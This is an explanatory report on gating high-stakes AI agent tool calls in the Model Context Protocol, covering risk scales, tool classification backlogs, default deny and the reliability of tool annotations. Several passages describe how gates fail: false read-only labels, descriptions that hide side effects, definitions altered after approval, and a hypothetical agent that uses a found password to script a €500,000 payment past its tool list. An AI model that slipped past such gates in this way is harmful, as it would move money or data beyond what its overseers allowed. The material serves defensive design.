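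Reversibility also doesn't measure severity. Waghmare and Sufi class any message deliberately sent to an outsider as R4, so a birthday greeting to a client gets the same rating as the leaked password. Conversely, if an agent locks a hospital's doctors out of patient records for an hour, an administrator can fully restore access, but a patient may die in that hour. Waghmare and Sufi say their scale should not replace an assessment of severity.

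The number of people affected matters because it multiplies the harm to each, but it is a poor criterion on its own. A wrong dose of medicine that could kill one person is higher-stakes than a spelling mistake in a newsletter sent to 200,000. A gate may also be unable to determine the number, since a single email address can belong to a company-wide mailing list.

On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, compensation is enough only if the party whose authority the agent uses accepts the remaining difference. If an airline's agent cancels the wrong booking, the airline may consider a refund adequate, but a passenger who missed a funeral probably won't.

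One way to combine the four criteria is to estimate the harm that remains after the best available recovery:

*H* = *D* + *L* + *C*

Here *D* is the harm done before anyone repairs the damage, *L* is the loss that repair cannot undo, and *C* is the cost of the repair, each added up over everyone affected. A call is high-stakes if the worst plausible *H* exceeds a limit the organisation has chosen. The greeting has an *H* near zero even though nobody can unsend it. For the shop's deletion, *D* is the time without an order table, *L* is whatever the shop cannot reconstruct of the 480 orders, and *C* is the cost of a technician's afternoon. For the leaked password, *L* may be far larger than *D* or *C*. Someone still has to estimate the terms and decide how to compare money with privacy or injury, but the formula prevents a gate from treating every irreversible act as grave or every reversible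 one as safe.

### Rating the job instead of the call

Nobody could estimate *H* by hand for every public tool, so Stein used O\*NET's ratings of occupations as a substitute. Stein put workers' answers to the survey question about the impact of their decisions on a scale from 0 to 100, and called occupations that scored below 50 low-stakes and those that scored above 75 high-stakes.

The ratings in O\*NET's *Work Context* apply to whole occupations, so a tool takes on the rating of the job it supports. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, a web page that compiles the ratings, ranks family doctors first among 894 occupations, at 4.99 out of 5. A tool that reminds their patients of appointments would count as high-stakes if a classifier matched it to that job. In Stein's data, the most used server in the worldwide high-stakes group manages Google Workspace and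 can send email, so this measure counts even a birthday greeting sent through it as a high-stakes action.

The scale can also rate dangerous tools too low. Software developers score only 2.55 out of 5, or about 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, which falls in Stein's low-stakes band. Yet a tool that supports software development may be able to delete a live database. Bicycle repairers score 4.79, slightly higher than anaesthesiologists at 4.73, which is somewhat reasonable because a badly fitted brake can kill a cyclist. But the survey measures the usual results of a worker's decisions, while a gate must account for the worst that one call could do.

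Another O\*NET question comes closer. Virginia Career VIEW, a careers website, words it as how serious the result would usually be if the worker made a mistake "that was not readily correctable". The question combines severity with reversibility, but it still produces one rating for the whole job.

A rough rating of occupations is defensible for Stein's purpose, which was to see where agents might be entering consequential work. Stein calls the ratings' absolute values imprecise and suggests that future work distinguish actions by duration and reversibility, among other things. A company that used the ratings to configure a gate would stop many harmless calls and miss some dangerous ones.

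### A laboratory where one team owns every tool

A simple division by tool name can work in some settings. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent for the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that schedules the instruments and robots in an automated laboratory. One MCP server offers the agent over 40 tools. Read-only tools run automatically, while tools that change something need the scientist's approval each time.

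The team can make this division because it wrote the tools and knows what each one does. It also restricted what the tools can do. The agent writes its own SQL to analyse experimental results, so it would normally be hard to tell from the tool's name whether a call might change the data. But the team gave the agent read-only access to the database, so nobody has to check each statement.

The division is coarse, since a small change to a device's settings needs the same approval as a full run of experiments. That may be reasonable with a scientist at the screen and a few dozen tools. The main result of the trials, which took place in simulated laboratories, was that the agent wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time. This does not show how many accidents the approval rule would prevent.

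Classifying other people's tools is much harder. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the tools' classes with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Sufi left two Stripe payment tools unrated because there was too little evidence of how they worked. Of the other 148, Sufi's rating matched the draft for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for 6. The differences were partly about whether an outsider might observe the change and who could reverse it. The review deliberately included every tool in the disputed middle classes, R1 and R2, so disagreement might be less common across all 536 tools. Still, Sufi co-wrote the paper that presents the scale, and a security team classifying an unfamiliar server's tools would have less information to base its ratings on.

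### How many real calls are irreversible

Selective gating is practical only if high-stakes calls are a small share of what agents do. The best available evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi classified 115 of their 536 tools (21%) as irreversible. The definitions differ, but agents also use some tools far more than others, so the share of high-stakes tools is a poor guide to the share of high-stakes calls.

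Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface, which other companies use to build agents. Claude judged each call using the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Anthropic checked the judgements against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons nobody could inspect the customers' calls by hand.

When the true share is so small, modest errors in classification can change the estimate considerably. Let *p* be the true share of irreversible calls, *s* the share of those that Claude recognises, and *f* the share of reversible calls that it wrongly labels irreversible. The measured share is then

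*m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

In Anthropic's measurement, Claude classified 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible. If it recognised 90% of the irreversible calls and mislabelled 0.5% of the others, the true share would be about 0.3%. If it recognised only half of the irreversible calls and mislabelled none of the others, the true share would be 1.6%. These error rates are invented, but in either case irreversible calls would be rare enough to check individually.

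Irreversible calls are rare, but they are not necessarily the high-stakes ones. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2. Retrieving a record changes no data, but it can show the record to the wrong person. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were executed, so some may have been simulations.

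The 0.8% also reflects the kind of work in the sample. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and long coding sessions with many file edits count for more because Anthropic sampled individual calls. Agents that deal with customers probably make irreversible calls more often. In Waghmare and Sufi's ordinary runs, many of them customer-service tasks, a rule requiring confirmation before every write would have interrupted 1,895 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. Many writes are reversible, so the 22% is not directly comparable with the 0.8%, but a company that automates its customer service may still need to gate more than 0.8% of its calls.

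## The argument that any list of high-stakes actions falls behind

The growth in tools is the greatest threat to a gate that relies on a list of tool names. Suppose a company lists every dangerous tool that its agents can call today. Next month somebody publishes a new payment server and an employee connects it, but its payment tool isn't on the list. The general argument goes like this:

1. A gate acts only on what its specification names.
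2. The specification names tools one by one.
3. New tools appear faster than anyone classifies them.
4. A tool that the specification doesn't name runs unguarded.
5. Some of the unnamed tools can carry out high-stakes actions.

Therefore, the share of high-stakes actions that the gate guards falls over time.

The conclusion also requires dangerous tools to keep appearing at about the same rate as other tools, as payment servers roughly did up to February 2026. If only ten dangerous tools were missing from the list and no more appeared, the guarded share would stay below 100% but wouldn't keep falling. Agents also have to call the new tools, because a payment tool can't move money if nobody installs it.

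### How fast a backlog grows

Suppose reviewers have classified all 177,436 tools in Stein's count and can classify another 20,000 a month. At ten minutes per tool, that is full-time work for about 20 people. If there are *N* tools at the start and the number doubles every *d* months, there are *N* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> tools after *t* months. Reviewers who classify *q* tools a month, and always have more waiting, have by then covered *N* + *qt*. The reviewed share is

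*s* = (*N* + *qt*) / (*N* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>)

If the number doubles every 2.5 months, there are 709,744 tools after five months. The reviewers have covered 277,436 of them, or 39%.

The doubling time is an assumption, because growth may have sped up or slowed down since Stein collected the data. The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time.

| Assumed doubling time | Reviewed after 5 months | After 10 months | After 24 months |
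|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 39% | 13% | under 1% |
| 5 months | 78% | 53% | 13% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% | 84% |

If the number of tools doubles every 12 months, the reviewers keep up for almost a year because fewer than 20,000 new tools arrive each month. By then the total and the monthly arrivals have both nearly doubled, and a backlog starts to form. The fastest growth rate can't last long, since it would produce about 138 million public tools after two years.

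The backlog grows because the number of tools grows exponentially while the number of reviewers stays fixed. If 15,000 new tools appeared every month, the same team would never fall behind. If the number of tools doubled every 2.5 months, the team would have to review about 57,000 tools in the first month and 227,000 in the sixth to keep up.

The model also counts every tool equally, which understates what the reviewers could achieve. Only 36% of the tools in Stein's data are action tools. If the reviewers reviewed those first and the proportion stayed the same, they would have covered 64% of action tools after five months. They could do better still by starting with the servers that people install most. But they would first need a rough classification of every tool to decide which ones to review carefully.

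### Rules about classes of effect

A specification can restrict kinds of actions instead of naming individual tools. The rule "ask before spending money" covers every payment tool, including any published tomorrow. A sandbox without network access stops every tool that needs the network. The number of rules then depends on how many kinds of harm the company wants to prevent, which grows much more slowly than the number of tools.

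But someone still has to decide which tools spend money. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system that governs 32 tools with 16 security policies. Its tools for fetching web pages and searching the web share a policy for web clients, which a new search tool could also use without anyone writing another rule. But somebody would have to add the new tool to the table that assigns each tool to a policy. If people do this by hand, the table can develop the same backlog as a list of dangerous tools.

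Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that does the sorting automatically. It sits between the agent and an MCP server and works in four steps:

1. When the server sends its list of tools, the program passes each tool's name, description and input schema to Claude Sonnet 5.
2. The model labels what the tool does (such as read, delete, send or spend), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.
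3. The program stores the labels and compares them with the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. Each rule says to allow, ask or deny, and the strictest matching rule applies.
4. If no rule matches, or the model was unsure of its labels, the program asks the user.

To test the labels, Yan had three people classify 120 tools and then simulated a ban on each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned class and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but increased unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped only a little because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, and most of the misses came from labels above it.

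The model was also inconsistent on hard cases. Yan had it classify ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time.

These error rates may overstate errors on ordinary tools, because Yan deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools. They may also understate errors on dishonest tools, because both the people and the model read only what each server's author had written. Neither could detect a tool that deletes files without mentioning it, and Yan didn't test descriptions written to fool the classifier. The program also ignores the arguments of each call, so it treats a €5 payment and a €500,000 payment alike. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

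### Automatic classification and the tools it misses

Automatic classification removes the backlog even if some labels are wrong. Yan's program classifies each tool when the agent first discovers it, before the agent can call it, so no tool waits for a reviewer however fast the total grows. If the classifier misses a constant share *m* of high-stakes tools, the gate guards a constant share, 1 − *m*, as the number of tools grows.

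However, at a constant miss rate, the number of missed tools still grows in proportion to the total. Stein's data includes about 63,900 action tools. If they all needed a gate, a 1% miss rate would leave about 640 unguarded. Most action tools do nothing very dangerous, so the real number would be lower. If one in ten needed a gate, the classifier would miss about 64.

A single company cares more about the few high-stakes tools its own agent uses. If the agent has *k* of them and the errors are independent, the chance that the classifier misses at least one is 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For ten such tools, that chance is about 10% at a 1% miss rate and 78% at Yan's 14%. The usefulness of automation therefore depends heavily on how low the miss rate can go.

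Language models have done well on some classification tasks. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used one to sort applications that use MCP by features such as how they store their configuration. The model's labels matched human labels in 98.3% of cases on 50 applications, and in 96.5% on a later sample of 30. But these figures leave out cases where the model answered "Unsure", which it did at least once for 529 of the 1,723 applications. Predicting what harm a tool could do is also harder than seeing whether a program keeps its settings in a file or a database.

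Simple rules do much worse. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that searches servers' source code for tools and flags those that look destructive, based on verbs such as "delete" or "send" in the name, a warning in the description, and a few other signs. In 40 repositories examined in full, it flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools. It didn't detect 131 of them as tools at all, often because the code created them indirectly, for instance by generating them from a table. A gate that reads the list of tools a server sends to its clients wouldn't have that problem, but the program flagged only 29% of the 188 destructive tools it did find.

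Yao and colleagues got much better results from language models that could read the source code. They used two models from different companies, with a third to settle disagreements, and compared the models' labels with those of two human annotators on a sample of 60 tools. The annotators were sure about 56 of the tools, and the models agreed with them on 51 of those. For the other five, the models labeled as destructive an action that the annotators considered reversible or harmless. Such mistakes lead to unnecessary caution, which is much safer than missing a dangerous tool.

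The sample is too small to establish a miss rate of 1%, but it suggests that a classifier does better when it can see what a tool's code does. A company can give its classifier the code for open-source servers it runs itself. For a server that someone else runs, the classifier usually has only the tool's description, and the server's owner can change the code at any time.

### Default permit and default deny

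A tool that the list doesn't name runs unguarded only under default permit, where the gate allows everything its rules don't forbid. Under default deny, the gate blocks everything its rules don't expressly permit, so a new payment tool, even one that nobody at the company has heard of, stays blocked until somebody approves it.

Security engineers have recommended denying access by default for decades. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this the principle of fail-safe defaults and argued that people will fail to consider some objects properly in any large system, so it is safer for the system to refuse access to those. Mistakes are also easier to notice under this default, because people soon complain if an administrator forgets to permit a tool they need, whereas a dangerous tool that the administrator forgot to forbid goes unnoticed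 until it does harm.

Thirty years later, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005) ranked default permit first and "enumerating badness", or listing everything known to be dangerous, second. Ranum, who had written firewall software in the 1990s, pointed out that early network managers blocked a few risky services and let everything else through. Whenever attackers found a weakness in another service, the managers had to block that service before anyone exploited it. The essay also compared the 75,000 or so viruses in a typical antivirus package with the roughly 30 legitimate programs on Ranum's own computer. A list of 30 permitted programs is much easier to maintain than a list of 75,000 forbidden ones that grows every month.

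A list of high-stakes tools is a list of bad things in Ranum's sense, although most of the tools on it have legitimate uses. The comparison is strongest for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that pays invoices might need to read email, look up suppliers and make payments, so its owner could permit a few tools and block the rest. Nobody can write such a short list for a general assistant, because its users may ask for almost anything.

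Ranum's critics raised this problem at the time. Quest (2005), in a mailing-list exchange with Ranum reproduced in *Hacking*, agreed that listing good things is better where possible. But Quest described companies that install such a system without knowing everything their software does, perhaps because the developers who knew have left. Many things break, the staff try to fix the rules, and they eventually give up on the product. Ranum replied that default deny wouldn't work for a service provider and that the essay had never claimed it would. A company that offers a general assistant to the public is in a similar position, since it can't know in advance which tools its customers will need.

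Blocking tools makes an agent less useful, and the effect grows with the number of tools a task needs. Suppose a gate allows 95% of the tools that users' tasks require, and a task fails if any of its tools is blocked. If the blocks are independent, 77% of tasks that need five tools succeed, and 60% of tasks that need ten. The problem gets worse as new tools are added, if people want to use them. In the backlog model, an agent under default deny could use only 39% of public tools after five months. The reviewers would be just as far behind, but their backlog would leave users without features rather than without protection.

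A gate can also ask a person about tools that aren't on its list instead of blocking them, though this means many more prompts. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes hosts that let users choose which tools run automatically and that ask for approval before running the others. But Yao and colleagues found that 32 of 41 popular open-source hosts and agent toolkits have no approval step in their default set-up, so many developers and users start with default permit.

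Default deny also blocks only the tools that nobody has approved. Once the payment tool is on the permitted list, the gate allows payments of any size unless another rule limits the amount. And if staff approve every requested tool without reviewing it, the company in effect has default permit again.

### Tools that exist and tools an agent can reach

The backlog model counts every public tool, but an agent can call only the tools on servers connected to its host. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* explains that many hosts also let users switch off a connected server. According to Guo and colleagues, some clients can connect to only one server at a time, while others can connect to several.

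This reduces the number of tools that a company has to review. Stein's data contain about nine tools per server, so an agent with five average servers has about 45. At ten minutes each, one person could classify them all in a day. If the company adds a server every month, each new server adds an hour and a half of work. The company's workload is the same whether the world has 177,000 tools or ten times as many.

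The answer is different for a company that makes a host for millions of people, because any ready-made list of dangerous tools it ships has to cover whatever its customers might connect. A regulator publishing a standard list would have the same problem. For both, the relevant number is much closer to the total number of tools in use, and new tools keep arriving.

Even a single agent may soon have access to more than a few dozen tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) predicts an MCP tool for every operation in every application, and its test environment already exposes each service's full functionality through large collections of tools. Official servers have typically exposed about a fifth of the available operations, so full exposure could turn 45 tools into more than 200. A team of reviewers could still manage that many, but a person using an assistant at home would find it harder.

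Each tool definition takes up space in the model's context, which has also limited how many tools are practical. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) describes a way around this limit, in which software keeps short summaries of the available tools and loads a tool's full definition only when the tool seems relevant to the task. According to the paper, this works poorly if the tools have cryptic names, and people still have to do some curation. But if this method works, developers have less reason to keep an agent's tool collection small, and only a small collection is feasible to review by hand.

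Many tools also connect to the same service. Stein notes that a volunteer published a Google Calendar server in December 2024, and that Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools to their assistants in April and August 2025. A list has to name each of these tools, but a check at the calendar service itself could cover them all and any that appear later. Similarly, a list with one rule for each of the 58,915 capabilities that Tang and colleagues identified would be about 1/22 as long as a list with one rule for each tool. Someone would still have to match each new tool to a capability, and a tool that does something new would need a new rule.

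### Agents that find or write tools during a task

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one advantage of MCP is that several servers can be connected to an agent while it runs. If an agent can search a registry and connect to whatever it finds, it can potentially reach every working tool in that registry. The reply that only connected tools matter therefore depends on someone connecting them before the agent starts work.

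A list written beforehand fails here, but a gate can still work because the host has to make each connection and can run a check at that point. The host can refuse new servers or accept only those from an approved catalogue. It can also classify each new tool before the agent calls it, as Yan's program does, although the result depends on the classifier's accuracy.

Agents that write their own tools are harder to handle. Suppose an agent has no payment tool, but it can run code and finds a password for the company's payment service in a file. It can write and run a short script that sends €500,000. No server lists the script as a tool, so there is no new name to add to a list of high-stakes actions and no description to classify. The gate receives only a call to the tool that runs code, which the agent may use hundreds of times a day for harmless calculations.

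Stein expects that such agents could expand what they can do without any human effort, and that tool creation may outgrow human oversight. Stein adds that the number of public tools could fall if agents made reliable tools whenever they needed them. Counting public tools would then stop being a useful way to monitor agents. A company that kept its list fully current with the public registries would miss the scripts.

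An agent that can write code is limited less by the tools it starts with than by the passwords, files and network addresses it can reach. Default deny can apply to those too. A company could keep the payment password away from the agent, or block network requests to any address its work doesn't require. A script that needed that password or a blocked address would then fail, even if nobody had foreseen the script.

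The argument therefore defeats lists that name dangerous tools individually and allow everything else, unless the agent has a small, stable set of tools that it cannot add to. It doesn't defeat rules about classes of effect, or default deny. Whether these work depends on whether the gate can get reliable information about what each tool does, and whether an agent under default deny remains useful enough that people leave the gate on.

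## Risk labels carried by the protocol

Reviewers fall behind because they have to classify tools that other people write. MCP lets server authors do some of this work by attaching risk labels to each tool. A gate can then use the labels on a new payment tool even if nobody at the company has heard of it. Labelling keeps pace with the growth in tools as long as authors fill in the labels, but a gate that uses them is reliable only if they are true.

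### Four labels and their defaults

MCP's risk labels are its tool annotations, which have been part of the protocol since March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four annotations, each either true or false. A March 2026 Model Context Protocol blog post gives an example of how a host could use each of the four.

| Annotation | Meaning of "true" | Value if the author leaves it out | What a host could do |
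|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, and not only add to it | true | Show a warning first if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

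`destructiveHint` applies only to tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a host should treat a tool without annotations as one that can change things, destroy data and interact with external systems.

Suppose a host runs read-only tools without asking, runs non-destructive tools and tells the user afterwards, and asks before everything else. The user connects it to some accounting tools. The first, `delete_supplier`, has correct labels:

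```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

The host prompts the user for confirmation before it deletes anything. If the connection drops after the user confirms, the host can safely send the call again, because deleting the same supplier twice has the same effect as deleting it once.

Another tool, `list_invoices`, only reads data, but its author didn't add annotations. The host therefore applies the defaults and asks the user unnecessarily. The same defaults would make the host ask before using the `send_payment` tool defined earlier, which has no annotations either. A host that treated missing annotations as a sign of safety would run both tools without asking.

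The last tool, `tidy_records`, has `readOnlyHint` set to true, but it deletes every invoice more than a year old. The host runs it without asking the user. The author may have lied, or may have added the deletion long after writing the label, and the host can't distinguish either case from a tool that really is read-only.

All four defaults are the most cautious values, so a label changes what a careful host does only if it presents the tool as less risky than the default. Those are also the labels a dishonest author would write. Labeling a tool as destructive has no effect, because a careful host would already treat it as destructive.

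Labels can miss high-stakes actions even when the author is honest. A payment adds a transfer to a ledger and overwrites nothing, so an author could reasonably label `send_payment` as non-destructive. The host above would then make the payment before telling the user. Like a list of tool names, the labels don't reflect a call's arguments. The meaning of `openWorldHint` also depends on where the server runs, since "outside" could mean outside the company's network or outside one computer.

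### Hints and contracts

MCP's developers saw the trust problem while reviewing the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use it knowing that it was untrusted. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

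As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give it. This kept the labels available to companies that run their own servers and required no extra work from server authors, who could leave the fields out. But it left hosts with the hardest question, which is which servers to trust. According to the March 2026 post, most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust.

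The same post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision and should be useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are enforced and so must hold whatever the server's author wrote. If a proposed label is useful only when it is true, the maintainers want its proposers to look for a contract in the authorisation system, the transport layer or the runtime.

In the accounting example, the read-only label on `list_invoices` is a hint. If the company gives the server a password that lets it read invoices but not change them, that restriction is a contract, because a deletion will fail however the author labelled the tool. The laboratory agent described earlier had this kind of protection when it wrote its own database queries.

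By the maintainers' test, a gate for high-stakes actions needs a contract, because it has to stop a harmful payment even if the server's author was careless or dishonest. A hint is enough for a display title, since a bad title does little damage, but a host needs some other reason to believe `readOnlyHint` before skipping a confirmation because of it. The post advises client developers to use annotations mainly for the user interface and to rely on deterministic controls for safety.

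### How many tools have labels

For each of the 98,291 tools in their copy of the official registry, Trofimov and Novikov also recorded whether each annotation was true, false or missing. A missing `destructiveHint` defaults to true, whereas an explicit false indicates that the host can be less cautious.

| Share of tools with | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
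| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set to either value | 65.8% | about 38% |
| `destructiveHint` set, and applicable | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| `destructiveHint` true, and applicable | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Much of the labelling in the first column comes from Pipeworx, which publishes 45% of the tools and gives every one of them all four annotations. This doubles the apparent share of fully labelled tools. Most Pipeworx tools are labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, a combination that accounts for 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of tools from other publishers.

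The share falls from 65.8% to 12.9% because most tools with a `destructiveHint` are also labelled read-only, which makes the hint irrelevant. Only 12.9% of tools have a usable label for whether their changes are destructive, and about three-quarters of those are labelled non-destructive. Excluding Pipeworx barely changes these figures. In Stein's data, 36% of tools were action tools. If the proportion here is similar, only about a third of the tools that can change something have a usable label.

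A careful host would treat far more than 3.1% of tools as destructive. Another 26% have no annotations, so they count as destructive by default, which brings the total to at least 29%. Without Pipeworx, the total is at least 50%. Most of these tools count as destructive because nobody labelled them, and many probably only read data.

Labels were much rarer in a smaller sample of popular open-source servers. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected a client to 100 servers and found annotations on 325 of their 1,856 tools (17.5%). The two studies cover different populations, since Trofimov and Novikov included only servers with a web address, while the smaller study started from GitHub stars and left out servers that generate their tools as they run. Neither study weighted the tools by how often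 agents call them.

Even complete and truthful labels would leave out information that a gate needs. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. An `idempotentHint` of false signals that the host shouldn't retry, but it doesn't show whether the first payment went through. Some services accept an idempotency key, a unique number that lets them recognise a repeated request, but MCP has no annotation for one. Nor does it have an annotation that names the tool for reversing an action, so people had to write that information by hand for Kang and colleagues' gate. Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which effects can go wrong, including duplicated payments and refunds for payments that never happened. The annotations can't fully express what a host would need to prevent any of the eight.

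### Descriptions that don't match the code

The census shows what authors declare, but Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so it can't show whether the declarations are true. The best evidence on accuracy concerns the descriptions that accompany the labels. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with source code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program works in three steps:

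1. It collects the tool's name, input schema and description, and the code behind it. The code includes helper functions up to three levels down and sensitive operations such as web requests.
2. It asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description is consistent with the code, and separately whether it is inconsistent.
3. If the two answers differ, it shows the model both sets of reasons and asks for a final decision.

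The program prompts the model with both questions because the wording affects the answer. On 400 real tools that people had checked, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when prompted about consistency. When prompted about inconsistency, it found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. With both questions and the final decision, it found 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of its alarms were false.

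The program flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 11.3% of tools had no description to compare. To measure the program's errors, people checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools chosen at random. They found that 8 of the flagged tools had accurate descriptions and 5 of the unflagged tools had inaccurate ones.

The program missed mismatches in five of the 200 unflagged tools sampled, or 2.5%. If that rate holds for all 15,123 unflagged tools, it missed about 380 mismatches. It correctly flagged roughly 1,830 more, for a total of about 2,200, or 13% of the tools with descriptions. By this estimate, the program found about 83% of the mismatches, less than the 97% in the balanced sample, because the full collection has about eight unflagged tools for every flagged one. The estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

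Many of these mismatches don't matter for gating. In the most common kind, 35% of cases, the description lists a capability the code lacks, such as searching cloud files when the tool searches only local ones. The agent may fail at its task, but it won't delete anything unexpectedly. About a quarter of the cases, some 470 tools, had side effects that the description left out. Some of the rest were also dangerous, because the code did something different from what the author described.

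One tool for placing orders on a financial exchange is described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code submits orders directly. A host that relied on this description would leave out its own check, which is close to the worst case for selective gating. Another tool is described as running SQL queries safely, but it executes any statement and saves the changes. A third is described as converting PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploads them to an outside service.

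Most mismatches probably don't come from attackers. Developers change code and forget to update the description, or describe features they plan to add later. Just 8% of the servers account for 60% of the mismatches, so checking those servers' developers more carefully would help. The study compared code only with descriptions, and the four annotations may be more or less accurate than those. But the same people write both, and any classifier that reads only descriptions, like Yan's, will repeat the errors in them. Shi and colleagues could study only servers whose code was available, which excludes many remote ones.

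### Changes after approval

An accurate label can become false. Suppose a user reads the definition of `list_invoices` on Monday, sees that the tool is labeled read-only, and approves it. The server runs on its owner's computer, so on Tuesday the owner can rewrite the label, the code or both. A new owner who bought the project, or an intruder who took over the server, could do the same.

One defence is pinning, in which the host computes a fingerprint of a tool's full definition, including the description, schema and annotations, when the user approves it. Each time the host fetches the tool list again, it compares the fingerprints. If they differ, it blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again. Another defence is signing, in which the publisher attaches a cryptographic signature that lets the host check who wrote the definition and whether anyone has altered it since.

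| Change | Does pinning detect it? | Does the publisher's signature detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder without the signing key alters the definition | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher alters the definition | Yes | No, because the publisher signs the new one |
| The publisher alters only the code | No | No |
| The definition was false from the start | No | No |

The case in the third row is the most serious for remote servers. If the owner changes `list_invoices` so that it also deletes data but leaves its definition alone, the fingerprint and signature still match. A company can avoid this on a server it runs itself by pinning the whole program, so that new code needs a new approval. It can't pin a program on someone else's computer. Even a pinned program may pass requests to an outside service, and the owner of that service can change it.

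Pinning also raises false alarms, because the fingerprint changes when an author corrects a spelling mistake in a tool's description. Pinning only the schema and annotations would avoid these alarms, but the host would then miss malicious changes to the description, which can redirect the agent because the model reads the description when it chooses a tool.

The July 2026 version of MCP makes definitions easier to compare, although its designers had other reasons for the changes. According to the protocol's changelog, a server's tool list no longer varies between connections, and servers should return the tools in a consistent order, so a host can take one fingerprint of the whole list. Each list must also include `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which a client can treat it as fresh. With a value of 3,600,000, a host may rely on labels up to an hour old. Hosts can subscribe to notifications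 of changes, but the server sends these, so a dishonest owner can leave them out.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) treats missing integrity and verification controls as a separate class of threat. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extension that would check an attestation, a verifiable statement about a server, before a host admits the server. This check could keep out unapproved servers, which is valuable because anyone can publish one. The work began with a need to let an agent use Google's own servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Google would still operate those servers, though, and could change their code after the host admitted them.

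### Sensitivity labels, runtime labels and preflight checks

Several proposals would give the protocol a richer set of labels. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed the main proposals as drafts. In April 2026 the maintainers set up an interest group to consider them. The group has facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI and can only recommend changes.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status in the April 2026 charter |
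|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity labels (SEP-1913) | Labels for private or sensitive data that a tool returns | Draft |
| Preflight checks (SEP-1862) | A way to ask which labels apply to a call before making it | Draft |
| Runtime labels | Labels that can change from one call to the next | Open question |

A tool's risk label currently applies to every call, so an author whose tool can both read and delete data has to label every call as though it deletes. A preflight check, which Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* calls tool resolution, would fix this. Before calling a tool, the host would send the proposed arguments to the server and ask for labels that fit them. The server could then distinguish a database query that reads from one that deletes, or mark a `send_payment` call for €500,000 as needing more care than one for €5. But the answer would come from the same server that runs the tool,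 so the host would have no more reason to believe it than to believe the original label. The host would also have to send another request before each call it wanted to check.

Sensitivity labels describe data instead of tools. A server could mark a medical record as private, and the mark would stay with the record as the agent worked, so that a host could refuse to send it to an outsider. People at GitHub and OpenAI proposed these labels after finding gaps in the existing ones while running MCP in their own products. *Added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, an open pull request by kapil8811, offers experimental code for the proposal, including a label for how severe the outcome of a call could be. This label comes closer than any of the four existing annotations to providing the information needed to gate high-stakes actions.

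The July 2026 specification adopted none of these proposals and lists no new annotations among its changes. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). A proposal must be final by the mid-January freeze to be included. Older drafts also need sponsorship from a working group or the core maintainers before their next formal review, according to Model Context Protocol's development plans. Even if the proposals succeed, thousands of existing servers will lack the new labels until their authors add them.

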